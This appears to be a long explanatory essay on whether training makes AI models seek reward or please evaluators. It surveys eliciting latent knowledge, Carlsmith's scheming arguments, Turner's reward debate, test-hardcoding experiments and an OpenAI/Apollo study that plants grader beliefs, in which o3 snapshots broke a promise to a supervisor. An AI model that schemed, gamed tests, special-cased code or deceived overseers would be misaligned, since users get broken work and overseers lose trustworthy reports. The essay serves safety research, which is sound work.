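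If people label any cases wrongly, training favors the simulator over the translator. Suppose 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong because the people were fooled. The translator disagrees with those 100 labels, while a good simulator agrees with all 10,000.

Christiano and colleagues look for extra training rules that would favor the translator, then try to think of a possible world in which each rule fails. One idea is to compare answers across many inputs. If tampering is obvious in one scene and hidden in a nearly identical one, a reporter that mentions it only in the first looks suspicious. Their counterexample is a reporter that keeps its stories consistent by the checks people can apply. Doing so may take less computation than translating a very complicated predictor.

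They also consider favoring a reporter that works with only one predictor, since a translator depends on the details of the predictor it translates. But a bad reporter could memorize what its predictor looks like and give nonsense answers with any other. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* adds a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A simulator could satisfy this by using that state to choose randomly among the stories a person would believe.

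These counterexamples show that each rule could fail, which is enough for Christiano and colleagues because they want a method that works even in the worst case. When they wrote, Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%. They don't claim that ordinary training would usually produce the simulator.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn the argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their version of the simulator, the evaluation simulator, gives whatever answer the evaluator would consider most likely. In one example, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect and makes no mistakes in training. A model trained on the labels may learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. The two policies differ only on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

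They call two goals *ambiguous* on a set of training conditions if the same policies are optimal for both under every one of those conditions. They prove two results about evaluators:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the model can learn, every model that scores as well as possible under all conditions is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between models that score perfectly in training may produce an evaluation simulator.

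The first is a precise version of the claim that exploiting the evaluator earns more reward wherever the evaluator errs, and it applies only to models that never miss a point. The second is the underdetermination argument, and it depends on the word "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues conclude that no method based only on behavior can produce an honest model *with certainty*. A method that produced one 99.9% of the time would be consistent with the theorem. They also assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which Christiano and colleagues treat as a major difficulty in itself.

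### What breaks the tie

One way to think about the choice between motives is as an update on evidence. If $A$ and $B$ are two motives and $D$ is the behavior that scored well in training, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}$$

When both motives would produce exactly the same behavior, the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change. If helping began as 20 times more likely than approval-seeking, it is still 20 times more likely after a million perfect scores. Gradient descent isn't literally an update of this kind, but the same reasoning applies. When the training data favors neither motive, the outcome depends on which motives the network, the algorithm and the order of training make likely.

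*Scheming AIs* (Joe Carlsmith, 2023) asks how likely training is to produce an AI that seeks high scores in order to gain power later, which Carlsmith calls scheming. He finds a counting argument most persuasive. If scoring well in training is a good way to gain power, almost any long-term goal gives an AI a reason to score well, whether it wants paperclips, knowledge or gold coins. Goals that lead to high scores without a plan to gain power must match what the evaluator rewards much more closely. Training could therefore arrive at many more goals that lead to scheming than goals that don't.

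One objection to counting possible goals is that training doesn't choose among them at random. A thousand scheming goals with a starting probability of 0.001% each add up to 1%, far less than one helpful goal at 50%. Counting alone would also imply that neural networks never generalize, because the vast majority of functions that fit the training data behave arbitrarily on new inputs. Networks do generalize, so their biases can easily outweigh the number of alternatives. Carlsmith accepts that counting arguments can go wrong by neglecting selection pressure in training, and he treats the count as a reason for concern, not as a probability.

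Carlsmith gives less weight to a related argument from simplicity, that training can give a schemer the simplest available goal because many different goals would lead a model to scheme. But a schemer and a helpful model both need detailed concepts of honesty, reward and human wishes to score well, so the schemer's only simplicity advantage is in which concept its goal points to. The schemer also has to do extra reasoning about when to cooperate, and Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. Overall, he puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat better than people at most things, and comes out of standard training on long, varied, real-world tasks.

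The count also depends on a schemer being able to do every task as well as a model that cares about the task. Carlsmith doubts this if goals and abilities are hard to separate, as they seem to be in people. He imagines two equally capable applicants for a job on a factory farm. One loves animals and wants to donate the wages to animal charities, and the other enjoys the work. The animal lover would probably do the job worse, because he would be gentler with the animals and distressed by what he saw. If models are like this, scheming lowers reward, and the tie is no longer exact.

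A model might acquire a long-term goal before or after it understands that it is in training. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect gold coins in separate episodes. As long as the model doesn't know about other episodes, the goals "get gold coins now" and "get gold coins over all time" lead to the same behavior. Developers can separate the two goals by offering the model fewer coins now in return for more later and penalizing it if it accepts.

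The same test may fail once the model understands training. A model that wants coins over all time can see that accepting the offer would lead developers to change its goal, so it declines, behaves like the model that wants coins now, and scores just as well. The assistant that wants to spread would also pass up a staged chance to copy itself if it suspected a test. So varied training can remove such motives early on, but it becomes less reliable as the model learns about its situation.

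Training might also turn a harmless model into a schemer because scheming scores better. Gradient descent moves in tiny steps, each of which has to improve the score, and it isn't clear that a path of such steps leads to scheming. Carlsmith compares the process to adjusting the connections in the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, to make him care about the distant future. No tiny adjustment seems likely to do that. He doesn't rule the path out, because people have had similar intuitions that eyes couldn't evolve, and they were wrong.

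Unlike the coin agent, a language model already knows a great deal when feedback training begins. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) hypothesizes that a small set of personas explains much of the knowledge expressed in the text that models learn from. If the most central persona tends to be truthful, feedback training might only have to bring it out. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) points to evidence that pretraining supplies some of what this would require. Models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and researchers have found, without using labels, patterns in models' internal activity that track the truth.

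Pretraining text also describes raters, graders, benchmarks and reinforcement learning. A pretrained model can represent the ideas of wanting to help and wanting approval before it receives any scores, so pretraining makes both easier to reach than they would be from scratch. Which of the two it favors is an empirical question about particular models.

### More varied tasks and reasoning about reward

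Alex Meinke's *Physics of RL* (2026) builds a toy model of how this tie might break during training. He divides a model's outputs into those in which it reasons about how to get reward and those in which it relies on habits suited to the task. Both kinds can eventually reach a perfect score, so which one training favors depends on which improves faster.

Let $p$ be the share of outputs that involve reasoning about reward, $s_R$ their average score, and $s_L$ the average score of the rest. The overall average is $p\,s_R + (1-p)\,s_L$. As long as $s_R$ exceeds $s_L$, training makes reasoning about reward more common. But if that reasoning starts out rare, training mostly improves task-specific habits, which may raise $s_L$ to $s_R$ before reasoning about reward becomes common, in which case it stays rare permanently.

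Training on more kinds of tasks can change which habit a model learns fastest. A habit of asking what the grader wants could carry over from coding to law to cookery, whereas a trick for one kind of coding task helps only there. Adding a new kind of task then speeds up learning of the general habit but not of the narrow trick.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Under the basic policy-gradient update, when $p$ is small, $1/p$ falls at a rate proportional to the gap $s_R - s_L$. Reasoning about reward takes over if

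$$k\,G > \frac{1}{p_0}$$

where $p_0$ is its share at the start, $G$ is the learning rate times the gap, added up over training until the other outputs catch up, and $k$ is how many times faster transfer between tasks makes the habit grow. Suppose each task passes on a tenth of its effect to every other task, so that $k = 1 + 0.1(N-1)$ for $N$ tasks, and suppose $G = 10$. If the model reasons about reward in one output in 1,000 at the start, the habit takes over with about 1,000 tasks. If it does so in one in 10,000, it takes about 10,000 tasks.

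This fits Meinke's result that the number of tasks needed forms a roughly straight line when plotted against the starting share on logarithmic scales. He found similar behavior in simulations with up to 10,000 tasks that varied in difficulty and in how closely they resembled one another.

The result assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the task-specific skills. It also assumes that an output either involves such reasoning or doesn't, that transfers from different tasks simply add up, and that improving at one kind of output doesn't help with the other. Meinke calls several of these assumptions unrealistic and says nobody should take the details too seriously. He thinks that relaxing the last one, so that task skills also help a model that reasons about reward, would make such reasoning easier to learn.

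Commenters on his post raised other problems. Thinking about the grader uses effort that the model could spend on the task, which the toy model ignores. Arithmetic, careful checking and reading the instructions also transfer well, just as reasoning about reward does. If general honest skills transfer as easily as guessing what the grader wants, more varied tasks might strengthen both without changing the balance between them.

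Meinke's definition covers both a model that wants reward for its own sake and one that wants it as a means to something else, so even a confirmed result wouldn't show which motive a model has, or that it behaves badly. He notes that a model that habitually thinks about reward might behave well in a new situation by asking what a good evaluator would reward there. He proposes testing the theory on small language models in which researchers have deliberately raised the initial share of such reasoning, training them on different numbers of tasks and checking whether that reasoning takes over as predicted.

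Variety in training corrected the coin agent by exposing a crude substitute for the goal. But if the toy model is right, variety might have the opposite effect in a model that can reason about its evaluator. It might favor pleasing the evaluator, the one substitute that never loses reward.

### Underdetermined does not mean equally likely

Defenders of feedback training can accept all this and still expect it to produce helpful models, because the motives that fit the data need not be equally probable. Shah and colleagues say that inductive biases will typically make one outcome much more likely than the other. Friedl and colleagues' second theorem doesn't cover a training method that reliably favors honesty.

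The game experiments support the defenders on this point. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Color and shape had predicted the reward equally well in training, yet the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The results were consistent when they repeated training from different random starting points, so the learning algorithm favored color even though the training data did not.

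In the coin example, however, the agent didn't learn the intended goal, and the designers couldn't have predicted from the training scores which goal it would learn. Language models may plausibly lean toward helpfulness, because they learn so much about people before anyone scores them. To check for this, developers need cases where they know the evaluator would approve of the wrong answer, and they have to keep those cases out of training so that the wrong answer isn't rewarded. Such a test can distinguish an assistant that wants to help from one that wants approval. It works on an assistant that wants to spread only if that assistant doesn't recognize the test.

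## The reply that models learn what was rewarded, not to want reward

Neither the coin agent nor the sphere agent behaved as if it wanted reward, although both were trained with it. Alex Turner thinks we should usually expect this. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reinforcement learning builds up whatever ways of acting led to reward in the past, and that the trained agent probably won't care mainly about reward itself. If he is right, an assistant could keep scoring well without wanting its evaluator's approval.

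### The robot that collects trash

Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. His argument goes like this:

1. Pressing the button gives the robot nothing. It triggers an update that changes the robot's network.
2. Just before the update, the robot was recognizing a piece of trash, gripping it and carrying it to the can. The update makes it more likely to do these things in similar situations.
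3. After many updates, the robot finds and collects trash in a wide range of places.
4. Eventually it is clever enough to learn that the button causes the updates, and it could seize the button. But its decisions come from responses to trash, and no update has ever strengthened a plan to get the button pressed.
5. It can also predict that pressing the button would strengthen button-pressing, after which it would collect less trash. Since it cares about trash, it has a reason to leave the button alone.

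Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because few people would assume that an agent wants its cognition updated. Sam Ringer makes the same point in *Models Don’t “Get Reward”*. Ringer says that if a model in training were conscious, it would wake up with no memories, act for a while, black out, and wake up again slightly altered, without ever receiving anything. On this view, training is more like breeding dogs to sit on command than giving them biscuits for sitting.

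An agent could still learn to want reward. If someone eats a pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward strengthens that thought along with the others, and the person becomes slightly more inclined to act for the sake of reward. So Turner's conclusion depends on what the agent is thinking when the reward arrives. He sees no particular reason for an agent early in training to be thinking about reward. If the trash can is in a blue room, the agent might equally be thinking that putting trash in the can will lead to seeing a blue wall, and nobody worries that training will produce an agent that wants blue walls.

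He also answers the argument that training must produce agents that want reward because it selects for agents that get a lot of it. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people don't spend their lives trying to maximize it. And if the robot gets reward exactly when trash reaches the can, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for getting trash into the can. Selection therefore can't favor a robot that wants reward over one that wants tidiness, for the same reason that perfect scores couldn't separate the three assistants working on the broken program.

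Textbooks contain proofs that certain learning algorithms end up with the policy that maximizes reward. Turner replies that these proofs need conditions that real agents don't meet, such as very thorough exploration, since an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. If the proofs applied to people, he says, your own learning algorithm could force you to cross the world for cocaine you had never tried.

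In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to *model-free* policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust the policy directly and don't require a world model for planning. He had earlier withdrawn the claim that reward always strengthens the computations that came before it, and now says that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The difference matters because the update moves the weights in whatever direction makes the output more likely. Even if the assistant repairs the program by reasoning carefully about the code, the easiest change might be to strengthen a shallow link between that error message and that edit.

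### Whether reward hacking refutes the argument

Turner disputes the claim that language models must want reward because they now often exploit flaws in their tests. He argues that the phrase "reward hacking" covers two things. In *specification gaming*, a model finds an unintended route to a higher score, for example by writing the expected answers into its code. In *reward optimization*, it tries to raise the score for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that computes it. He says his essay was about reward optimization, while researchers have observed almost entirely specification gaming. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step toward modifying its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

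This is a fair defense of what the essay claimed, but it gives users little protection. An assistant that writes the expected answers into its code leaves the program broken, whatever it wants. The two categories are also sometimes hard to tell apart. Commenters cited a model that was told to make a function run quickly and instead overwrote the timer so that it always reported zero. Steven Byrnes classed the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, rather than part of it, though he agreed that borderline cases probably exist.

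The Anthropic result is also evidence only about tampering. An assistant that never touches the scoring program but picks every word to please its grader would also be optimizing reward. Turner acknowledges that nobody knows how to test for this reliably. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" as shorthand for doing well, or copying the way people write about AI. Or it might want the reward, either for its own sake or for some further purpose.

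Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022. In his essay that year, he pictured a robot that starts out knowing nothing, and he assumed an agent would acquire other goals before it had any idea of reward. But a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. It has also read many stories in which clever AIs pursue reward, and it might come to act like one. He still predicts that standard training won't produce a model that reliably tampers with its reward signal at the expense of its task. By "reliably" he means that the model chooses a higher signal over a finished task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, when no one has instructed or trained it to maximize reward.

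That leaves room for much evaluator-pleasing. Redwood Research says signs of motives resembling reward-seeking are starting to appear, and warns that focusing on AIs that care specifically about reward would miss other motives that are about as plausible.

### A button the agent can avoid and a grader it can't

Cotra's training game is a claim about behavior, so it could come true even if no model wanted reward. Paul Christiano argued similarly in the comments on Turner's essay that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to score better than trying to complete the task. He would therefore usually expect gradient descent to select that policy over time. He also thought that people were weak evidence for Turner's view, because human brains do a lot besides learning from reward.

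Much of the disagreement depends on exploration. Byrnes argued that if reward and task completion coincide early in training, an agent might come to want either one, or both. If it comes to want the task done and then becomes clever enough to understand how its training works, it could, like a sensible person avoiding cocaine, avoid experiences that would teach it to want something else.

Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, replied that this is plausible if reward differs from what the designers want only when the AI seizes control of the reward, but less plausible if the two always differ slightly. An AI trained on human ratings can almost always score a little higher by working out which answer the rater will like best, so training keeps rewarding it for doing so.

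Finnveden's reply shows that Turner's argument gives us good reason to doubt that training will produce an AI that hijacks its own reward, but much weaker reason to doubt that it will produce one adapted to its graders. Seizing the button is a separate act that the trash robot never has to perform, but the assistant can't avoid its evaluator, which scores every report it writes. A few lies that the evaluator misses, even accidental ones, can start training the assistant to lie more.

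Byrnes answered that a small, steady advantage needn't be decisive. *Regularization* (methods that discourage some settings of the weights) could favor a policy that scores slightly worse. That is possible, and a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model had this effect in the earlier blind-spot calculation.

Another objection is that even if no trained policy aims at reward, researchers try to invent algorithms that get more of it, and they keep the ones that succeed. This makes poor exploration less reassuring, because researchers will try to improve an algorithm that misses high-scoring behavior. But researchers also care about efficiency and about methods that work on many tasks, and they can patch exploits they notice. Their choices are also better evidence of how well future models will score than of what those models will want.

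### Learning to use reward as information

The writer Gwern objects that Turner's restriction to model-free training doesn't exclude models that plan. A model-free algorithm can train a network that itself learns to pursue reward, which Gwern illustrates with a choice between two levers, one of which gives a reward.

Suppose a simple network with no input trains until it always pulls the left lever, which gives a reward. If the reward then moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left. More training will slowly teach it to pull right, but if the reward moves back, it will again pull the wrong lever. It has learned an action, as Turner would predict.

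Suppose a network with a memory gets the same training, but it also sees the history of its own rewards, and the levers are swapped from time to time. After training, its weights are frozen, yet when the levers are swapped it still changes to the other one after a few pulls without a reward. In effect it has learned to estimate how likely it is that a swap has happened. If the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time, the bad one gives a reward 20% of the time, and swaps occur about once in 100 pulls, then each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by $0.8/0.2 = 4$. After three failures in a row, a swap is still less likely than not, but a fourth makes it likely, so the best policy is to change levers then.

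The second network tracks reward in a way that the first doesn't. We can't tell from this whether it *wants* reward, because getting reward is the only thing worth doing in the example. It may use reward only as information about which lever to pull, but it would still meet the definition of a policy that tracks its evaluator.

The sphere agent could also see its past rewards but ignored them, presumably because the bot it followed in training always knew the right order, so it never needed them. Seeing the reward helped the lever network only because the right answer kept changing. Language models are probably closer to the lever network when they work on varied coding tasks, where an error message or a failed test shows what the evaluator expects this time. That fits the previous section's toy model, in which variety favors a general habit of working out what the grader will reward.

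Turner grants that a system does optimize reward if it works mainly by searching for plans with high reward. Best-of-$n$ sampling is a simple case, whether or not the language model inside it optimizes reward. He and Gwern disagree about how many real systems fit this description. Gwern counts AlphaZero, a game-playing program that looks ahead through possible moves, but Turner doesn't.

### Why learning the rewarded behavior may not be good news

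Turner concluded that researchers should worry less about finding a reward that is safe to maximize and more about which ways of thinking their rewards produce in models. He never claimed that his argument made reinforcement learning safe. It is reassuring only if we also assume that the developers rewarded the right behavior.

Suppose the person who trains the trash robot presses the button whenever the floor looks clean, even when the robot has swept the trash under a rug. The robot will learn to sweep trash under rugs, even if it doesn't want the button pressed, doesn't know there is a button, and doesn't intend to fool anyone. Similarly, an assistant that has learned to report success misleads its user just as badly whether or not it wants approval.

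Ringer distinguishes two dangers. In the first, raters approve of something they would reject if they knew more, and training makes it more common. In the second, training produces a model with an internal goal that closely matches what raters approve of, and the model looks for ways to achieve that goal, including deception. Cotra's training game had seemed certain to Ringer, but thinking of training as selection led Ringer to see it as something that could happen if training produced a goal-directed model. This view of training gives no reason to think the first danger is less likely.

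The distinction does matter when the evaluator changes. A fixed habit of claiming that a program works will score badly once the evaluator starts running the program, so training can correct it, whereas an assistant that wants approval will adapt to the new evaluator. Habits are therefore easier to catch, provided that developers have an evaluator that can detect them.

Turner's argument also implies that if training strengthens ways of thinking and not only final answers, good answers produced by bad reasoning could teach a model to reason badly. For example, a model might consider cheating before writing a program that passes its tests honestly. Even an evaluator that scored the program accurately would then reward the thought of cheating along with the honest result.

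### Training a cheater on honest code

Turner had suggested that perfect labels might still teach a model the wrong thing, and in 2025 Ariana Azarbal and colleagues tested this in a project he mentored. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems, each with test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to *special-case* its code, which means writing in a particular answer for a particular input.

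1. They gave the model a prompt that told it to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and said that it wouldn't be rewarded otherwise. Under this prompt, 28% of its solutions were special-cased, according to another language model that acted as judge.
2. They generated ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones, and then filtered out any remaining cheats. Azarbal also checked by hand and removed two or three special-cased solutions that the judge had missed. This left 146 honest solutions.
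3. They trained the model to reproduce these solutions, including the reasoning it had written before the code. One version trained with the original prompt in place. The other trained without it, as though the model had produced this reasoning and code unprompted.
4. They tested both versions on new problems of exactly the same kind.

The version trained with the original prompt cheated less than before. The version trained without it cheated significantly more, although every program it had trained on was honest.

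The written reasoning suggests an explanation. A language model that classified the 146 reasoning traces found that 50% mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. In one trace, the model had to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly listed 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the error, considered adding a condition to get round it, and then wrote the correct function. Most traces were less suspicious. In a random sample of ten, Azarbal judged seven innocent, one borderline and two suspicious.

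A simple calculation shows how honest programs could lead to more cheating. Let $h$ be the share of outputs in which the model sets out to pass the tests, $q_1$ the chance that it cheats in those cases, and $q_0$ the chance that it cheats otherwise. The overall rate of cheating is

$$h\,q_1 + (1-h)\,q_0$$

Training on the honest solutions lowers $q_1$, since none of them ends in cheating. But it also moves $h$ toward 32%, the rate in the training data. This raises $h$ for a model that seldom thinks about tests and lowers it for one that often does. The 32% is the only figure in the table that comes from the experiment.

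| Model | $h$ | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom thinks about tests, before training | 10% | 50% | 2% | 7% |
| The same model afterwards | 32% | 35% | 2% | 13% |
| Often thinks about tests, before training | 80% | 70% | 2% | 56% |
| The same model afterwards | 32% | 50% | 2% | 17% |

Other models show the same pattern. Azarbal and colleagues trained several OpenAI models on the same solutions from GPT-4o-mini, with and without the encouraging prompt. Without it, cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often to begin with. But every model cheated more when trained without the prompt than with it. That makes sense if the prompt already made test-focused reasoning likely, because training changes a model little when it reinforces text the model would have written anyway. Without the prompt, the same reasoning is less likely,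 so training on it changes the model more.

The comparison between models also helped to rule out *subliminal learning* as the full explanation. In subliminal learning, a model picks up traits from another model's outputs even when their content doesn't suggest those traits. This seems to work mainly between models built from the same base, but the effect carried over to other base models too. Subliminal learning may still have contributed to the result for GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

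### What the experiment leaves open

The most useful missing test is to train on the programs alone, without the reasoning. If the reasoning produces the effect, most of the effect should disappear. Azarbal agreed that this test would be valuable, as would rewriting the reasoning. She also predicted that selecting solutions to halve the mentions of tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models.

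A commenter suggested that filtering itself could have caused some of the effect. The problems that remain after filtering are those where special-casing is awkward, and on these a model may go no further toward cheating than talking about special-casing. Choosing among ten solutions reduces this distortion, because most problems then have at least one honest solution, but it may not remove it.

Azarbal and colleagues say they confirmed the effect only on this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, in which the model chose between an honest and a special-cased program. The multiple-choice version needed no judge to detect cheating, so missed cheats are unlikely to explain the result. They also say this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores an output under the prompt that produced it, whereas they removed the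 prompt before training. They were not surprised that removing the prompt pushed the model toward cheating, but they were surprised that this outweighed 146 honest endings.

The claim that honest solutions produced nearly as much cheating as dishonest ones depends on a comparison in which the dishonest solutions were trained with the prompt that encouraged cheating. Keeping that prompt probably taught the model to cheat mainly when told to. Training on dishonest solutions without the prompt produced the most cheating.

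Turner counts the experiment as a success for his view of reward, and it does support the idea that training shapes how a model reasons as well as what it does. But the reasoning here was text the model wrote, so training reinforced it directly, word by word. Turner's original claim was about computations inside the network, and an update can make the same words more likely without strengthening those computations. Other commenters pointed out that researchers had discussed models that score well for the wrong reasons long before his essay, and that someone who had never read it might have predicted the result.

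Even with perfect labels, a model can learn unwanted behavior if the labels cover only part of what the training reinforces. A perfect evaluator of programs will approve a correct program even if the model considered cheating while writing it. If the training also reinforces the written reasoning, the model may learn to consider cheating more often. Unlike the coin agent's failure, this one doesn't come from a difference between the training and test problems. Developers could have the evaluator score the reasoning too, but the model could then learn to please the evaluator by writing innocent-looking reasoning.

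The experiment shows less about where training would end up. None of the 146 solutions involves cheating, so a model that reproduced them perfectly and generalized the same way to new problems of the same kind would never cheat. One commenter guessed that much longer training would eventually push cheating below its starting rate. That seems likely to me because the data contain nothing else to imitate, but Azarbal and colleagues didn't report testing it. When they left the original prompt in place, cheating fell, as it should with perfect labels. The increase came from the contrast between the prompt that produced the outputs and the prompt used in training, and Azarbal has since worked on a method that reverses this contrast to reduce misbehavior.

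## Experiments on whether trained models track the evaluator

Researchers can test whether a model tracks its evaluator or has only learned a fixed habit by changing what it believes about the evaluator and seeing whether its behavior changes to match. The most thorough such test on large models comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. The full paper is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, and Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) summarize the work in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

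### Teaching a model what its grader likes

The researchers planted false beliefs about what the grader likes by *synthetic document finetuning*, which means training the model on realistic documents written as though the claim were true. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but they were rather silly, such as OpenAI's leadership insisting on a style of quotation mark, and the model might not have believed them. A capable model might also have recognized the prompt as a test and done what it thought the testers wanted.

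1. The researchers described a fictional world in which OpenAI's automatic code graders prefer one programming style. In one such world, the graders like Python programs that build lists with a comprehension, a compact one-line form, instead of a loop.
2. A language model turned the description into about 4,600 documents, including blog posts, memos and academic papers. One was a screencast script claiming that programs with comprehensions passed 96% of quality checks.
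3. They made a matching set about a rival authority with the opposite preference. The rival was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control that should matter little, a fictional EU law.
4. They trained one copy of the model on both sets, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
5. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used the style in question.

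The documents describe what each authority wants but not how AI models behave, because otherwise a model might imitate the behavior it read about. The researchers repeated the procedure for the choice between single and double quotation marks, and for the choice between catching errors and letting the program fail. None of these choices affects whether a program is correct.

Because of a problem in early trials, the documents also state a rival claim, that users want loops. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then planted only the claim that EU law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cares only about users might adopt the grader's style because it assumes that users like it too. The model can't assume this if the documents say that users want loops.

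Suppose the grader and the users disagree about comprehensions. Three models might behave like this, with invented percentages:

| What the model follows | Comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops | Comprehensions when users want them and the grader wants loops | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | 90% | 10% | +80 |
| The users | 10% | 90% | −80 |
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 0 |

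A zero or negative gap therefore counts against reward-seeking. But a model that ignores or forgets the documents also has a gap of zero. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and they say that with an unfamiliar model they couldn't tell whether a zero gap meant no reward-seeking or a failed setup.

For most results they convert the rates to log-odds before subtracting. If $R_1$ is the rate of comprehensions in the copy whose grader wants them and $R_2$ is the rate in the other copy, the gap is

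$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

This stops the measure from flattening out when a model already uses a style almost always or almost never. A rise from 1% to 5% is a gap of 1.65, while a rise from 50% to 54% is a gap of 0.16.

### Testing the method on models with known loyalties

The researchers first trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. For example, the grader-pleasing version favored the grader over users by 81 points.

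The method did less well on three other sets of tasks, where the user-pleasing version slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version of the model. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader, and the training to please users had a weaker effect than the other two kinds, although it did shift the model toward users on every set of tasks. This explanation is reasonable, but it suggests that the method is better at showing how a model has changed than which authority it follows overall. The researchers also trust changes more because one authority's documents may be more convincing than another's. That could bias any single measurement, but it can't explain a difference between two models trained on the same documents.

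They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with flawed tests, where both learned to cheat by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favor, measured on comprehensions, rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b after this training, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Redwood had separately judged that the training had a stronger effect on gpt-oss-120b. If the models had learned only to edit test files, the training should not have made them favor their grader's taste in quotation marks or loops.

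This is good evidence that training on exploitable tests can teach something more general than the particular exploit. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b also followed its grader's preferences far more than the unmodified Kimi K2.5 did, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the documents were about OpenAI's graders and leadership.

### What changed while o3 was training

The main experiment used four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, taken during reinforcement learning to improve its abilities, before any safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each snapshot, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks and scored only the style of the code, although ten of the sets involved an ethical conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report.

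Averaged over the 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the earliest snapshot to the latest against all three rivals, with an estimated probability of 1.000 in each case. The gaps between other pairs of authorities changed much less, though the one between users and EU law probably rose too (98%). The growth was clearest on short Python tasks. On realistic programming exercises, the chance that the grader's gap had grown was between 60% and 81%, depending on the rival. On coding tasks built around an ethical dilemma, the chance that its gap over users had grown was only 17%. Reward-seeking in this sense is a tendency on particular kinds of task, and the researchers avoid labeling whole models as reward-seekers.

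Later snapshots also mentioned the planted facts more often in their reasoning, so the gap may have grown just because they recalled the facts better. When the researchers counted only outputs that recalled the facts correctly, the average gap still grew against every rival, with at least 99.7% probability. But that filter kept at most 1.1% of the earliest snapshot's outputs on each of the ten sets with ethical conflicts. More reassuringly, the snapshots reported the facts about equally well when asked directly, and the gap grew even among outputs with similar amounts of reasoning.

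Another possible explanation is that as a model gets better at programming, it treats documents about code graders as more relevant to coding than documents about company executives. This would explain why the snapshots almost never mentioned the rivals' preferences in their reasoning, but so would reward-seeking. The researchers argue against the relevance explanation by pointing to the growth on tasks with ethical conflicts, which are less like routine programming. They suggest that setting the grader against Python's official style guide would be a better test, but they haven't run it.

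The finding that this tendency grows with reinforcement learning comes from a single training run. It fits Meinke's toy model, in which varied training favors reasoning about reward, but one run can't separate the effect of variety from that of more training.

### Breaking a promise

A preference about quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers also planted beliefs about honesty. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other read the same claims with the grader and the leadership swapped. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only with a restricted editing tool. To get the necessary permissions, they had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool.

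| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In the early snapshot, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high under the first belief, and in the late snapshot they were about 68 times as high. The difference between the snapshots was similar in a second test that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

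The late snapshot already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents didn't make it more dishonest. It mostly stopped breaking the promise when it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty. The researchers suspect that the documents drew attention to honesty in general, which would explain why the early snapshot became more honest under both beliefs.

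Changing what the model believed about its evaluator made it much more honest, which could give developers some hope, but that honesty might not last if the model came to believe that nobody was grading. The experiment also shows what models can do before safety training, but not how much safety training reduces their tendency to track the evaluator.

### Why the simpler test failed

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* also reports a version of the test that is easier to run, in which the prompt states the grader's preference and a rival's. This version detected the bias in models that the researchers had instructed to favor a particular authority. It also showed that both the early and the late snapshot of o3 favored the grader's preference over the rival's. But the gap didn't grow between the two snapshots, and on many comparisons it shrank.

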